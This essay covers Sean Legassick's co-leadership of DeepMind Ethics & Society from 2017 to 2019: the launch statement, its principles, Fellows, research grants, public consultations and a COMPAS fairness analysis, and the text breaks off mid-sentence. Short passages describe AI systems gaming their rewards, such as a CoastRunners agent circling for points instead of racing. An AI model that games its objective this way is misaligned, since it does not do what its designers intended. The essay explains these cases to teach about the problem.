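# Sean Legassick on DeepMind's approach to AI ethics and safety, 2017 to 2019

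## Sean Legassick's role at DeepMind and the record of public statements

Sean Legassick and Verity Harding led DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit that the AI company DeepMind launched on 3 October 2017 to study how AI affects society and to help engineers deal with ethical questions in their work. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced the unit in a short post on the company's website, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, and any account of Legassick's views has to start from that post.

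Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $650 million, and by 2017, according to Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, it was the world's leading AI research laboratory, partly because it had Google's money and computers. A parliamentary committee visited the company in September 2017 and recorded in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) that DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" by studying natural intelligence and applying the lessons to machines, and to develop the first general-purpose learning machine, one that could adapt to any task. One of the company's systems had cut the energy that a Google data centre used for cooling by up to 40%, and another, an app at the Royal Free Hospital in London, helped doctors react quickly to signs of acute kidney injury.

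### AI ethics and technical safety

AI ethics is the study of what people should use AI for, whom it benefits or harms, and who is accountable for it. Technical safety is research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. On an undated web page titled *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, DeepMind raised both concerns, asking how AI can benefit society without reinforcing bias or unfairness, and how to build systems that come up with new ideas and still behave reliably in the ways people want.

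DeepMind divided its technical safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means stating a goal so that a system pursuing it does what its designers intended. During their visit the Lords watched a program that had learned the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games. If such a program found a bug that raised its score without breaking any bricks, its designers would have a specification problem, because they had rewarded points when they wanted good play. Robustness means behaving well in conditions that the designers did not foresee, or when somebody is trying to trick the system. Assurance covers how people check what a running system is doing and step in if they have to. One obstacle to assurance is "blackboxing", the difficulty of seeing how a system arrives at its output, which came up during the Lords' visit as an important engineering challenge.

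Ethical questions can arise when nothing has malfunctioned. In *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, a WIRED UK article on the unit's launch, Temperton (2017) mentioned a Stanford University group that claimed its software could tell gay from heterosexual people by their faces. Better engineering would not settle whether anyone should build such software, and a more accurate version might well do more harm. Other cases are both technical and ethical problems. In 2015 Google's Photos app labelled some pictures of Black people "gorillas". The software had failed at its task, and the error repeated an old insult against one group of people.

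In 2017, people who thought about the risks of AI tended to sort themselves into two camps, "AI safety" and "AI ethics", according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. The article is based on Baird's profile of Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who has worked at DeepMind since that year. DeepMind had a similar division and described separate teams for safety and ethics, though it presented them on one page under one heading. Legassick worked on the ethics side, where he led what the company described as a team of ethicists and policy researchers who worked closely with its AI researchers.

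### Legassick's post

Reporters wrote little about Legassick when the unit opened. Temperton described him only as a "technology consultant", and SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), published the same day, 4 October, used the same words. Neither article named a previous employer, a client or a field of study, or made clear whether he had consulted for DeepMind itself or for others before joining. The identical wording suggests a common source, perhaps DeepMind's press office, in which case the two articles amount to one piece of evidence about his career.

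Reporters gave more detail about Harding's background than Legassick's. Temperton described Harding as a former government adviser who had managed policy for Google in Britain and the European Union, while SiliconANGLE reported that Harding had led public policy for Google's European business. Neither the reporters nor Legassick and Harding's own announcement described any division of duties. Having a technologist and a policy specialist in charge would suit a group that meant to take ethical questions into engineering teams, but it would be unsafe to credit Legassick with the technical half of the unit's programme and Harding with the rest based on their backgrounds alone.

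The dates of Legassick's tenure are also incomplete. Temperton wrote that the unit had about eight staff at launch, planned to have around 25 within a year, and had been in development for 18 months, which puts its start around April 2016. The launch coverage doesn't give the month Legassick joined that work, though it was October 2017 at the latest. None of these sources gives the date the job ended.

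### Public appearances, 2017 to 2019

Searches for Legassick's name across the web, the news and research-paper archives found no talk, panel or interview from these years. The record does include the one jointly signed post and a few occasions that Legassick attended or might have attended.

The earliest occasion is the Beneficial AI conference of January 2017, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar in California. The conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a widely cited list of aims for AI research. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes the full programme and a group photograph with names. Legassick is standing between the roboticist Anca Dragan and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, and Harding is in the seated row in front. The caption does not list employers, but according to Temperton's timetable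 DeepMind had been preparing its ethics unit for most of a year, and the most likely explanation is that both future leads were there on the company's behalf.

Legassick is not among the listed speakers at Asilomar, and nothing Legassick said there is on record. Several others from DeepMind were on the programme. Viktoriya Krakovna, who was also at the Future of Life Institute, gave one of the opening talks on 6 January, and Suleyman joined a panel that afternoon on how AI was automating and augmenting work. The next day Hassabis spoke in the session on whether and how people would create human-level AI, and Legg spoke in the session on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Legg and Krakovna then discussed the technical research agenda with researchers from other organisations, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

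The morning of 8 January covered law, policy and ethics, which Legassick's unit would take up nine months later. Conn listed nobody from DeepMind among that morning's speakers. The closest was Kent Walker of Google, who sat on a panel about AI and law with Kate Crawford of Microsoft and MIT and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Legassick and Harding would later praise the work of three scholars by name in the launch statement, including Crawford and Calo. Nick Bostrom and Jeffrey Sachs, who both became outside advisers to the unit, spoke on other days. Legassick had therefore spent several days among people the unit later drew on, but whether any of these connections began at Asilomar is guesswork.

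Legassick's absence from the programme is weak evidence that he did not speak. Conn's schedule lists breakout sessions on two afternoons without names or subjects, and the organisers posted talks only with the speaker's approval, under an informal promise of confidentiality. Legassick could have argued at length in a breakout session without any public record of it.

Eight members of the Lords committee visited DeepMind's headquarters in King's Cross on 13 September 2017. The committee recorded that they met Hassabis, Suleyman (then head of applied AI) and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist in the health team. Legassick is not on this short, specific list and so probably took no part in the meeting.

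On ethics, the company told its visitors about the Partnership on AI, an industry forum it had helped to create, and about the independent panel that reviewed its health work. They also discussed regulation, including the idea of a kite mark, a label for AI products that met an agreed standard, and a worry that premature rules would hinder research. In the same note, the House of Lords recorded that DeepMind would establish "an internal ethics unit within the next year", and the unit launched less than three weeks later. Because the committee summarised the conversation without attributing remarks to anyone, the note is evidence of the company's position shortly before the launch but cannot be taken as evidence of Legassick's.

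The launch statement of 3 October followed, the only text from the period that names Legassick as an author. Harding also signed it, and a reader cannot tell who drafted which sentence or where one deferred to the other. DeepMind filed the post under "Company" on its website, and it reads as a corporate announcement. It is good evidence of what Legassick was willing to endorse publicly. Without a later text to compare it with, a reader cannot know how Legassick would have answered a sceptical interviewer, or whether Legassick's opinions changed over the following two years.

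Press coverage of the launch does not fill the gap. The International Business Times quoted the two leads, but took the quotation from their post. Temperton interviewed Suleyman at DeepMind's headquarters and also quoted two of the unit's advisers, Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle, but not Legassick. Suleyman's answers about the unit should not be attributed to Legassick, even though the two may have agreed entirely on policy. Some of the answers were plainly personal. For example, when asked where the idea for the unit came from, Suleyman described seven or eight years as an activist before DeepMind existed.

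A month after the launch, on 2 November 2017, DeepMind hosted a discussion of AI's benefits and harms at WIRED's festival in London. MIT Media Lab's *Poet of Code @ WIRED Festival UK* names only one speaker, Joy Buolamwini, who was to open the session with a keynote on algorithmic bias. As one of the unit's leads, Legassick could plausibly have chaired the discussion or spoken at it, but his participation is unconfirmed.

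The last item dates from 3 September 2019, when DeepMind released "AI for everyone", an episode on ethics in *The Podcast* (2019), its series presented by Hannah Fry. The interviewees were Harding, the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and the research scientists William Isaac and Silvia Chiappa. Legassick was not interviewed. The further reading for listeners included ProPublica's investigation of bias in criminal sentencing software, the work by Julia Angwin that Legassick and Harding had cited in 2017. DeepMind credited Harding as "Co-Lead" of the unit, which implies that Harding still shared the post almost two years after the launch, but the company did not name the other lead in its notes to the episode.

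## The October 2017 launch statement on ethics and technical work

Near the start of the launch statement, Legassick and Harding wrote that technology "is not value neutral" and that technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social effects of their work. They were rejecting the familiar view that tools are neither good nor bad and only their users deserve praise or blame, but the post gives no argument against it. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel and his co-author Ghazavi offered one in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). They noted a long-standing concern that technologies can "lock in" particular values and relationships of authority, and added that designers can encode a richer set of values in an AI system than in a simpler artefact. A program that ranks job applicants already contains somebody's decision about what makes a good employee, whereas a hammer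 leaves most choices to its user.

Even if design choices favour some outcomes over others, the point about responsibility needs further argument, because technologists share those choices with managers, customers and regulators. Suppose a researcher publishes a general method for recognising faces, another company turns it into a product, and a police force misuses it. Legassick and Harding's sentence implies that the researcher has some responsibility, but doesn't specify how much.

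They also argued that innovation has never guaranteed social progress, so people have to fight for good outcomes and build in protections "from the beginning". This was a change of emphasis for DeepMind. Eighteen months earlier, Demis Hassabis had told MIT Technology Review, in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the company's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments, because "we're nowhere near anything we would be worried about". Hassabis was discussing the company's ethics board and probably had much more advanced AI in mind. The launch statement was about systems already in use, for which the time to start building in protections had come earlier.

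Legassick and Harding took it as a premise that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. They wrote that working out what this means in practice would take rigorous scientific inquiry. "Meaningful" is hard to define. Tom's Hardware's article on the launch, *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, used the example of a system that runs a city's traffic lights. Having a person approve every change from red to green would defeat the purpose of the system. Control would have to mean something looser, such as setting the system's limits and being able to switch it off, but a supervisor who had come to trust the system might not notice an error in time.

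A system can be under a person's complete control and still not benefit society, because that person can use it to hurt somebody. DeepMind addressed this problem in at least one field by staying out of it altogether, signing public pledges against the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

### Aims, principles and research areas

The unit had two aims: to support technologists in acting ethically in their daily work, and to prepare society for AI's effects so that people could steer them towards everyone's benefit. Legassick and Harding wrote that society's priorities and concerns must shape AI if it is to serve society.

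Legassick and Harding said they had developed the unit's principles with its outside advisers, other academics and civil society. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* listed five:

- social benefit
- rigorous and evidence-based research
- transparency and openness
- diversity and interdisciplinary work
- collaboration and inclusion

Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit* described what each of the five principles promised. For example, the unit would open its research to peer review and disclose whom it worked with. Only the principle of social benefit is about what AI should do. The other four are about how to carry out research and whom to include, and they would suit an institute studying almost any technology. Neither the launch statement nor these summaries mention a power to delay or stop a DeepMind project, so the unit's influence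 would depend on whether engineers took its advice.

According to Temperton, the unit had six research areas: fairness, privacy and transparency; AI's effects on the economy; governance and accountability; the use of AI to address the world's major problems; "managing AI risk"; and "AI morality and values". Specific topics included algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons. The list is broad for a group of about eight people, even one that expected to grow to around 25 within a year.

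### How ethics was meant to reach technical staff

Legassick and Harding only outlined their method. They planned research that would combine experts from the humanities and social sciences, voices from civil society and "technical insights from our team at DeepMind". This describes engineers contributing knowledge to a study of ethics. The first aim also requires engineering to draw on the study of ethics, but Legassick and Harding did not explain in the post how that would happen.

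Mustafa Suleyman gave a fuller answer, though it may not reflect Legassick's thinking. Suleyman told Temperton that DeepMind needed its own anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in autonomous weapons and in machine-learning bias. They would work with both the researchers and the teams developing applied software, giving feedback and introducing "new modes of critical thinking". Suleyman argued that engineers could not get this from reading a paper published outside the company.

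A sociologist in the same building can ask where the training data came from while the team can still change it. A published paper usually arrives after the design is finished, and is written by someone who has rarely seen it. But people who work for the same company may find it harder to tell a team to abandon its project. Twenty-five people also could not have followed every project closely, so someone would have had to choose which teams got their attention. Neither Suleyman nor the two leads explained how that choice would be made.

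Pushmeet Kohli, a research team leader at DeepMind, had a similar view of safety, according to the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He compared making AI robust and reliable to keeping a bridge standing, which is part of designing the bridge and not a side project left to a few specialists after it is built. Kohli's comparison and Legassick and Harding's phrase "from the beginning" both require a technical team to address such problems as it designs a system, though people disagree more about what counts as an unfair algorithm than about what counts as a collapsed bridge.

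### The unit, the ethics board and the safety researchers

Two of the unit's six areas, "managing AI risk" and "AI morality and values", could also describe the work of a technical safety team. Tom's Hardware interpreted the first as the unintended consequences of using AI. DeepMind already had people working on such consequences and a separate body for the most distant ones.

That body was the ethics and safety board, which dated from around the time Google bought the company. Suleyman told Temperton that the board focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, and that its concerns were ten, 20 or 30 years away. 9to5Google, relaying a report in The Economist's 1843 magazine, said that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, and that the board would have sole control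 of any AGI DeepMind built. DeepMind did not disclose the board's members, so outsiders knew little about it beyond these second-hand accounts of its remit.

As described, the new unit studied AI's effects on society, the board would govern AGI, and technical researchers worked on making systems reliable. The boundaries are less clear in practice. A system can become more general gradually, and none of these accounts gives the point at which a question would pass from the unit to the board. A question about "morality and values" also wouldn't change much as systems became more general. For example, whether a machine should follow its user's wishes when they harm someone else is a question for both a present-day chatbot and an AGI.

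The division between the unit and the safety researchers is easier to defend, because they asked different questions. In 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers divided their field into specification, robustness and assurance. All three take a system's purpose as given, so they do not cover whether anyone should build it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories and limits them to technical solutions, leaving out matters such as training a system's operators.

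Assurance is closest to the launch statement, because people cannot meaningfully control a system if they cannot tell what it is doing. The safety researchers could supply the tools for this, and the unit could ask who should use them and on whose behalf.

### Whose values

Three years after the launch, the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel (2020) examined how the technical and ethical questions fit together in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He divided the task of aligning AI with human values into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, what values to encode. The paper shows how Gabriel came to think about the problem, but it is not evidence of what Legassick thought in 2017.

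Gabriel doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that the two parts are independent and engineers can therefore solve the technical problem first and load whatever values society settles on later. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It does not much resemble a theory of rights, under which there are things nobody may do to a person however large the total benefit. Engineers may find it hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise a total will respect such limits. If so, their choice of training method already makes some moral theories easier to follow than others.

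Gabriel presented this as a possibility, not a proven result. He allowed that the simple thesis might still be a good design goal, since people may want AI that is compatible with many sets of values, but engineers would have to work towards it deliberately. His argument, though tentative, adds a reason for building ethics in from the beginning that Legassick and Harding had not given. If an ethicist arrives after the engineers have chosen their methods, some options may already be gone.

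Some researchers hoped to avoid specifying values by having a system infer them from human behaviour. Gabriel replied that someone must still decide whose behaviour the system learns from, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. People also make choices that harm themselves, and people who have had little may have learned not to want more, so a system that served their observed preferences could entrench their disadvantage.

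The paper compares several things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour shows, the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, their interests, or values. Instructions fail because, as work on specification has shown, a system can follow them literally without doing what was intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions would fix that, and the safety researchers' definition of specification goes roughly that far. Gabriel went further because a person can fully intend something cruel or foolish.

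Gabriel preferred to align AI with principles, which can leave people free to direct a system while ruling out some uses of it. This again raises the question of who chooses the principles. Gabriel argued that because reasonable people disagree about morality, the task is to find principles they can accept as fair, not to identify the one true moral theory and program it into machines.

### An illustration: criminal risk scores

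Legassick and Harding cited Julia Angwin's "study of racism in criminal justice algorithms" as an example of groundbreaking work but did not discuss it in detail. The case illustrates where technical work ends and an ethical decision begins, though the analysis that follows comes from other researchers, not the launch statement.

Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used its scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending and a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending.

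| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, scored medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, scored low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased. Its maker, Northpointe, pointed to figures like those in the bottom row, which showed that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for defendants of any race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who used the scores, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal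 would see them very differently.

Both sides had the arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their two measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

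If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups, but the groups have different recidivism rates, its false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people with those reoffending rates. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, 510 people reoffend. The tool catches 306 of them and wrongly flags 204 of the 490 who do not reoffend, or 42%. In the second group, 390 people reoffend. The tool catches 234 of them and wrongly flags 156 of the other 610, or 26%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are far more likely to be flagged in the first. If engineers lowered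 the first group's rate of wrongful flags to 26% and the tool still caught the same 306 people, about 71% of flagged people in that group would reoffend, against 60% in the second. A judge who treated all flags the same would then be ignoring a real difference in risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required that scores be accurate as probabilities within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. This applies equally to a human judge who estimates risks without a computer.

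*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution. It separates the score from the recommendation based on it, and gives a procedure that keeps COMPAS scores accurate within each group while equalising the error rates of the recommendations. By Chouldechova's formula, though, a "high risk" recommendation would then imply a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, so someone would still have to decide that equal error rates matter more.

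A technical team can build a system to meet either measure, but it cannot learn from the data which one to choose, because that depends on whom an error hurts and how badly. Chouldechova observed that some agencies use risk scores to offer help, where a high score may be a benefit. Where a high score leads to jail, a wrongful flag can take away an innocent person's freedom, while a missed reoffender may harm a future victim just as seriously. Weighing these harms against each other is an ethical decision and, in court, also a political one.

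The reoffending rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data. The mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly changed the rates of wrongful high and low scores. Chiappa and Isaac, of DeepMind, raised a deeper objection in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019). They pointed out that arrests are a poor measure of crime, because police patrol some neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones, much more heavily than others. A tool that predicted every arrest perfectly would pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, but it would still reproduce any unfairness in the policing.

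Chiappa and Isaac therefore thought both tests were wrong for this case. They proposed drawing a diagram of how race influences each item in the data and deciding which of those influences are fair. The mathematics can measure an influence once someone has judged it unfair. They wrote that this judgement requires careful ethical and sociological thought, and the dataset alone may not be enough to settle it.

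## Outside advisers, funded research and public discussion

Near the end of the launch statement, Legassick and Harding invited readers to send in ideas. They wanted society's priorities to shape AI, and for that, people outside DeepMind would need some way to change what the company did. An organisation can inform the public by explaining a technology, or consult people by asking what they think while keeping the decision for itself. To give them influence, it has to commit to acting on their answers, or at least to explaining publicly why it has not.

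DeepMind appointed outside advisers, gave money to universities and paid for public events. Legassick's part in this is mostly unknown. AI Business reported in *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* that Legassick had been a policy adviser to the company, and people in that job often arrange such partnerships. But the organisations that ran the events did not name Legassick as an organiser or speaker.

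### The Fellows

The unit had six outside advisers, whom it called Fellows. In *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, Temperton named four: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and the diplomat and climate change expert Christiana Figueres. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) added James Manyika, chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm. Neither article named the sixth.

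According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, DeepMind expected the Fellows to provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's research. Coyle described the job to Temperton more modestly, as reviewing research, taking part in workshops and giving feedback. Oversight can mean a power to approve or reject, but none of these accounts mentions a vote on the unit's programme or a veto over DeepMind's products.

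The Fellows were unpaid and had signed no non-disclosure agreements, so they could criticise DeepMind without losing a fee or breaching a contract. "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere," Coyle told Temperton. But companies rarely show confidential plans to people who have not promised to keep them secret, so the Fellows may have known little about the projects they were free to discuss. Unpaid advisers with demanding jobs elsewhere also have little time to learn about a company's work.

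Coyle thought the unit could bring disciplines together more easily than a university could, because academic careers and most research funding reward people for staying in one field. Legassick and Harding valued the Fellows for their "diversity of thought" as well as their expertise. The five named Fellows came from different fields, but all were eminent, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that any of them was there to represent the patients, defendants or job applicants whom AI systems assess.

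Science Trends was probably mistaken when it reported that a panel including Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, would review the unit's conclusions as a further check. According to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, DeepMind set up a panel of nine experts in February 2016 to review its work with the National Health Service (NHS). Science Trends seems to have confused that panel with the unit's advisers.

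### Research grants and their disclosure

The unit promised to give researchers unrestricted grants and not to influence their results. Its transparency principle also covered "funding arrangements", according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017). However, Temperton reported that DeepMind might keep the amount of funding secret, although it would always disclose that it had funded a project.

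That exception matters because a reader who knows only that DeepMind funded a project cannot tell whether the company paid for one workshop or several years of somebody's salary. A researcher whose job depends on a company has more reason to avoid offending it, even if the grant has no conditions.

The best-documented grant went to the Oxford Internet Institute, part of Oxford University. Williams (2019) reported in a New Statesman investigation, *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, that DeepMind agreed in 2017 to fund research there on explaining algorithms and automated decisions in Europe and holding them to account. The project began in January 2018 under Sandra Wachter and also supported some of Brent Mittelstadt's work. DeepMind described the grant on its website, as its principle required.

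Williams then found that two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, both published after the start of 2018, did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. When Williams asked the institute for papers that did acknowledge money from Google or DeepMind, it supplied four, all written or published in or after April 2019. The grant may not have paid for the two earlier papers, and Oxford said that its researchers always acknowledge funding that supported a publication. Other academics told Williams that researchers normally disclose any corporate funding related to a paper's topic.

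The institute also refused to give the value of its individual grants from Google, though many other organisations that Williams contacted had given theirs.

Williams did not show that the money had changed anyone's findings. The institute pointed out that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently acknowledged DeepMind's funding in papers that criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Still, somebody who read only the two earlier papers would not have learned that DeepMind was funding their authors' work on a closely related subject, and may have had no reason to look for the notice on the company's website.

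DeepMind's other grants are harder to trace. DataEthics.eu listed the company among the funders of the AI Now Institute at New York University. The Verge, in *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017), had named AI Now and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence among the unit's academic partners. Quartz counted nine partner institutions, but a partnership does not necessarily involve a grant. On its *Safety and Ethics* page, DeepMind mentioned unrestricted grants to "several universities" without naming them.

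### The Partnership on AI

DeepMind also worked on ethics with its competitors, founding the Partnership on AI in 2016 with Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. The consortium, which included activist organisations and academic institutions, aimed to establish best practice in AI development. An agreement among competitors could make it easier for a company to adopt a costly safeguard, because it would worry less about losing business to rivals without one.

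Quartz reported in October 2017 that the Partnership had done little since May except retweet its board members. Mustafa Suleyman told Temperton that the Partnership was adding staff and that he expected it to commission research much like the unit's. He wanted DeepMind to begin work he did not see happening elsewhere, and admitted that it was a challenge to get "all the companies and researchers" to agree on a direction.

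### Talks and lectures

MIT Media Lab announced that DeepMind's session at the WIRED festival in November 2017 would open with Joy Buolamwini, an outside researcher, speaking about bias in algorithms. Ticket holders may have asked questions, but the event was advertised as a talk and a discussion, and its main purpose was to inform.

A larger lecture series, "You and AI", came the following year. The Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced it with DeepMind on 4 October, the day after the unit's launch. The Society had found that only one in ten people in Britain recognised the term "machine learning", which refers to computers learning from examples. The lectures were meant to help people understand the technology and how it might affect their lives.

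Demis Hassabis gave the first lecture on 30 April 2018. The rest of the programme, as the Royal Society (2018) set it out, gave much of its time to AI's social effects:

- 3 May: a panel on uses of AI in healthcare, science and robotics, with experts from Microsoft, Apple and universities
- 11 June: the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork on algorithmic fairness
- 17 July: Kate Crawford on biased data and inequality
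- 11 September: the economist Joseph Stiglitz on AI and work
- 28 October and 11 December: large events in Manchester and London, where the audience could question experts

Dwork discussed the problem that the criminal risk scores had exposed. She said researchers still struggled even to define algorithmic fairness, because the "ground truth of fair behaviour is so elusive".

Hassabis explained DeepMind's support for the lectures in terms similar to the launch statement's. The Royal Society (2018) quoted him as saying that AI's ethical impact depends on "the quality of societal debate and accountability" as well as on algorithms and data. The lectures could improve the debate, but they did not make DeepMind accountable to the audience. Angela McLean, who chaired the steering group for the lectures, said that society could benefit from AI only with the "buy-in of the people it is meant to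 serve". People might withhold their approval after the lectures, but the series had no procedure for turning their objections into a decision. It informed the public, and some speakers were well placed to criticise DeepMind's industry.

### The RSA's citizens' jury

DeepMind came closer to consulting the public through the Forum for Ethical AI, a project of the RSA, a British charity that works on social change. When the RSA announced the project, it said it would "co-produce" events with DeepMind. When a reader asked in the comments how independent the project would be, the RSA replied that it would run the project itself, with an advisory board independent of DeepMind and Google. *Democratising decisions about technology*, the RSA's final report of October 2019, states that DeepMind commissioned and funded the project's jury but had no part in designing or running it.

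A citizens' jury is a small group of people who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and agree on an answer. A market research company recruited a jury of between 25 and 29 people from across England and Wales, with a roughly even mix of positive, negative and neutral attitudes to technology. They met on four days between May and October 2018, questioned 24 expert witnesses and received £355 each for attending all the sessions. They considered the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" These systems make decisions about people or businesses, or help others make them, and may or may not use AI.

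The RSA also commissioned a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults. Only 32% knew that anyone used AI to make decisions, and 60% opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors, who had time to learn about the subject, were more inclined to set conditions than to refuse outright. Their question may have encouraged this, since a group asked for conditions will probably supply some, although the words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject the systems altogether.

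The jurors wanted training data that represented minorities properly, independent audits, and a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. They also thought a system should make predictions and leave decisions to a professional who knows how accurate the predictions are, can consider other factors, and has enough training to feel comfortable overruling the system. Legassick and Harding had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it, and the jury's conditions are a fairly practical definition for public services.

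Jurors' views also depended on who would use a system. They broadly supported automated decisions in the NHS, which they trusted and knew to be short of money, though they worried that patients' data might reach insurers. They were much more suspicious of police use of facial recognition. The RSA held two extra workshops for young men from ethnic minorities, whose experiences might have been overlooked in a representative jury. Participants said that removing bias from the data was only one step towards fairness, and that somebody also had to examine the effects on different groups. DeepMind could have met some of these conditions through better engineering, but that would not have resolved people's distrust of the police.

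The report is based on summaries written by RSA staff. The jurors checked and approved them, but the RSA acknowledged that its staff had shaped the result by deciding how to put the discussion together.

The jury's influence is less clear. The last session, on explaining automated decisions, involved the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which gave the jurors a possible way to influence public policy. Singh (2019), a co-author of the report, wrote that the RSA had since continued the work with NHSX, a health service technology body, in discussions about buying AI. Neither Singh's article nor the RSA's account of the partnership mentions any change DeepMind made because of the verdict, which suggests that DeepMind funded a serious consultation without committing to follow its conclusions.

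### The Involve roundtables

From September to November 2018, DeepMind and Involve, a charity that promotes public participation in decisions, held three half-day roundtables on how to involve people in the ethics of AI. The discussions focused on automated decisions in public services. One briefing paper gave the example of an algorithm that Durham's police used to predict whether suspects would reoffend.

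Involve's first briefing paper, *Exploring the multiple debates about AI and ethics*, described the participants as AI scientists, business leaders, ethicists, social scientists, people from the arts and specialists in public engagement. DeepMind and Involve were asking these experts how to consult the general public, whose members did not take part. Participants at the first meeting saw the difficulty with this, and Involve's *Drawing Out the Ethical Questions & Reviewing Existing Engagement* records one of their questions as "Should we be inviting the public to engage if we aren't listening to them?"

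At the second meeting, participants studied four earlier projects, including the RSA's jury. In another of the projects, a one-day event, the innovation foundation Nesta asked 23 members of the public to design algorithms on paper for a health service, choosing what data to use and what the algorithms should decide. The third meeting was about what to do next.

Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) set out the results. Participants advised organisers to ask about particular uses, such as credit scores or facial recognition, because discussions of "AI" in general lose focus. They wanted the government to map where it already used AI. They also wanted developers to involve the public before a product was finished, by discussing possible futures at the idea stage, testing scenarios during design and deliberating about deployment.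 An early discussion could include whether to build the system at all, which is much harder to raise once a company has spent money on it.

The participants disagreed about the purpose of public engagement and how far it should extend. Some thought consensus should not be the priority and that bringing out their differences was useful in itself. Involve warned that policymakers would struggle to make sense of the answers if every organisation asked the public different questions for different purposes. It conceded that its own subject may have been too broad and that a fourth meeting would have helped.

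The main product was a set of recommendations, which one participant offered to explore in another project on trust in technology. Involve also listed two questions for organisers to settle before consulting anyone: who will act on the results, and who will tell the public what changed.

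## How outsiders judged the approach and what came of it

Most published criticism of DeepMind Ethics & Society appeared in the first days after its launch. The unit had not yet published any research, so critics could judge only who owned it, who worked for it and how DeepMind had behaved before.

### Impartiality and the unnamed board

Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch pointed out that DeepMind hoped to profit from the same technology whose ethics it was paying people to study. Silicon Republic, which reported Lomas's argument, said the company would find it hard to stay neutral. This can be a problem even if nobody falsifies a result, because a company that picks the topics and hires the researchers can favour questions whose answers it would find acceptable. For Google, a study of how to make an advertising algorithm fairer is much less threatening than a study of whether it should collect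 so much personal data.

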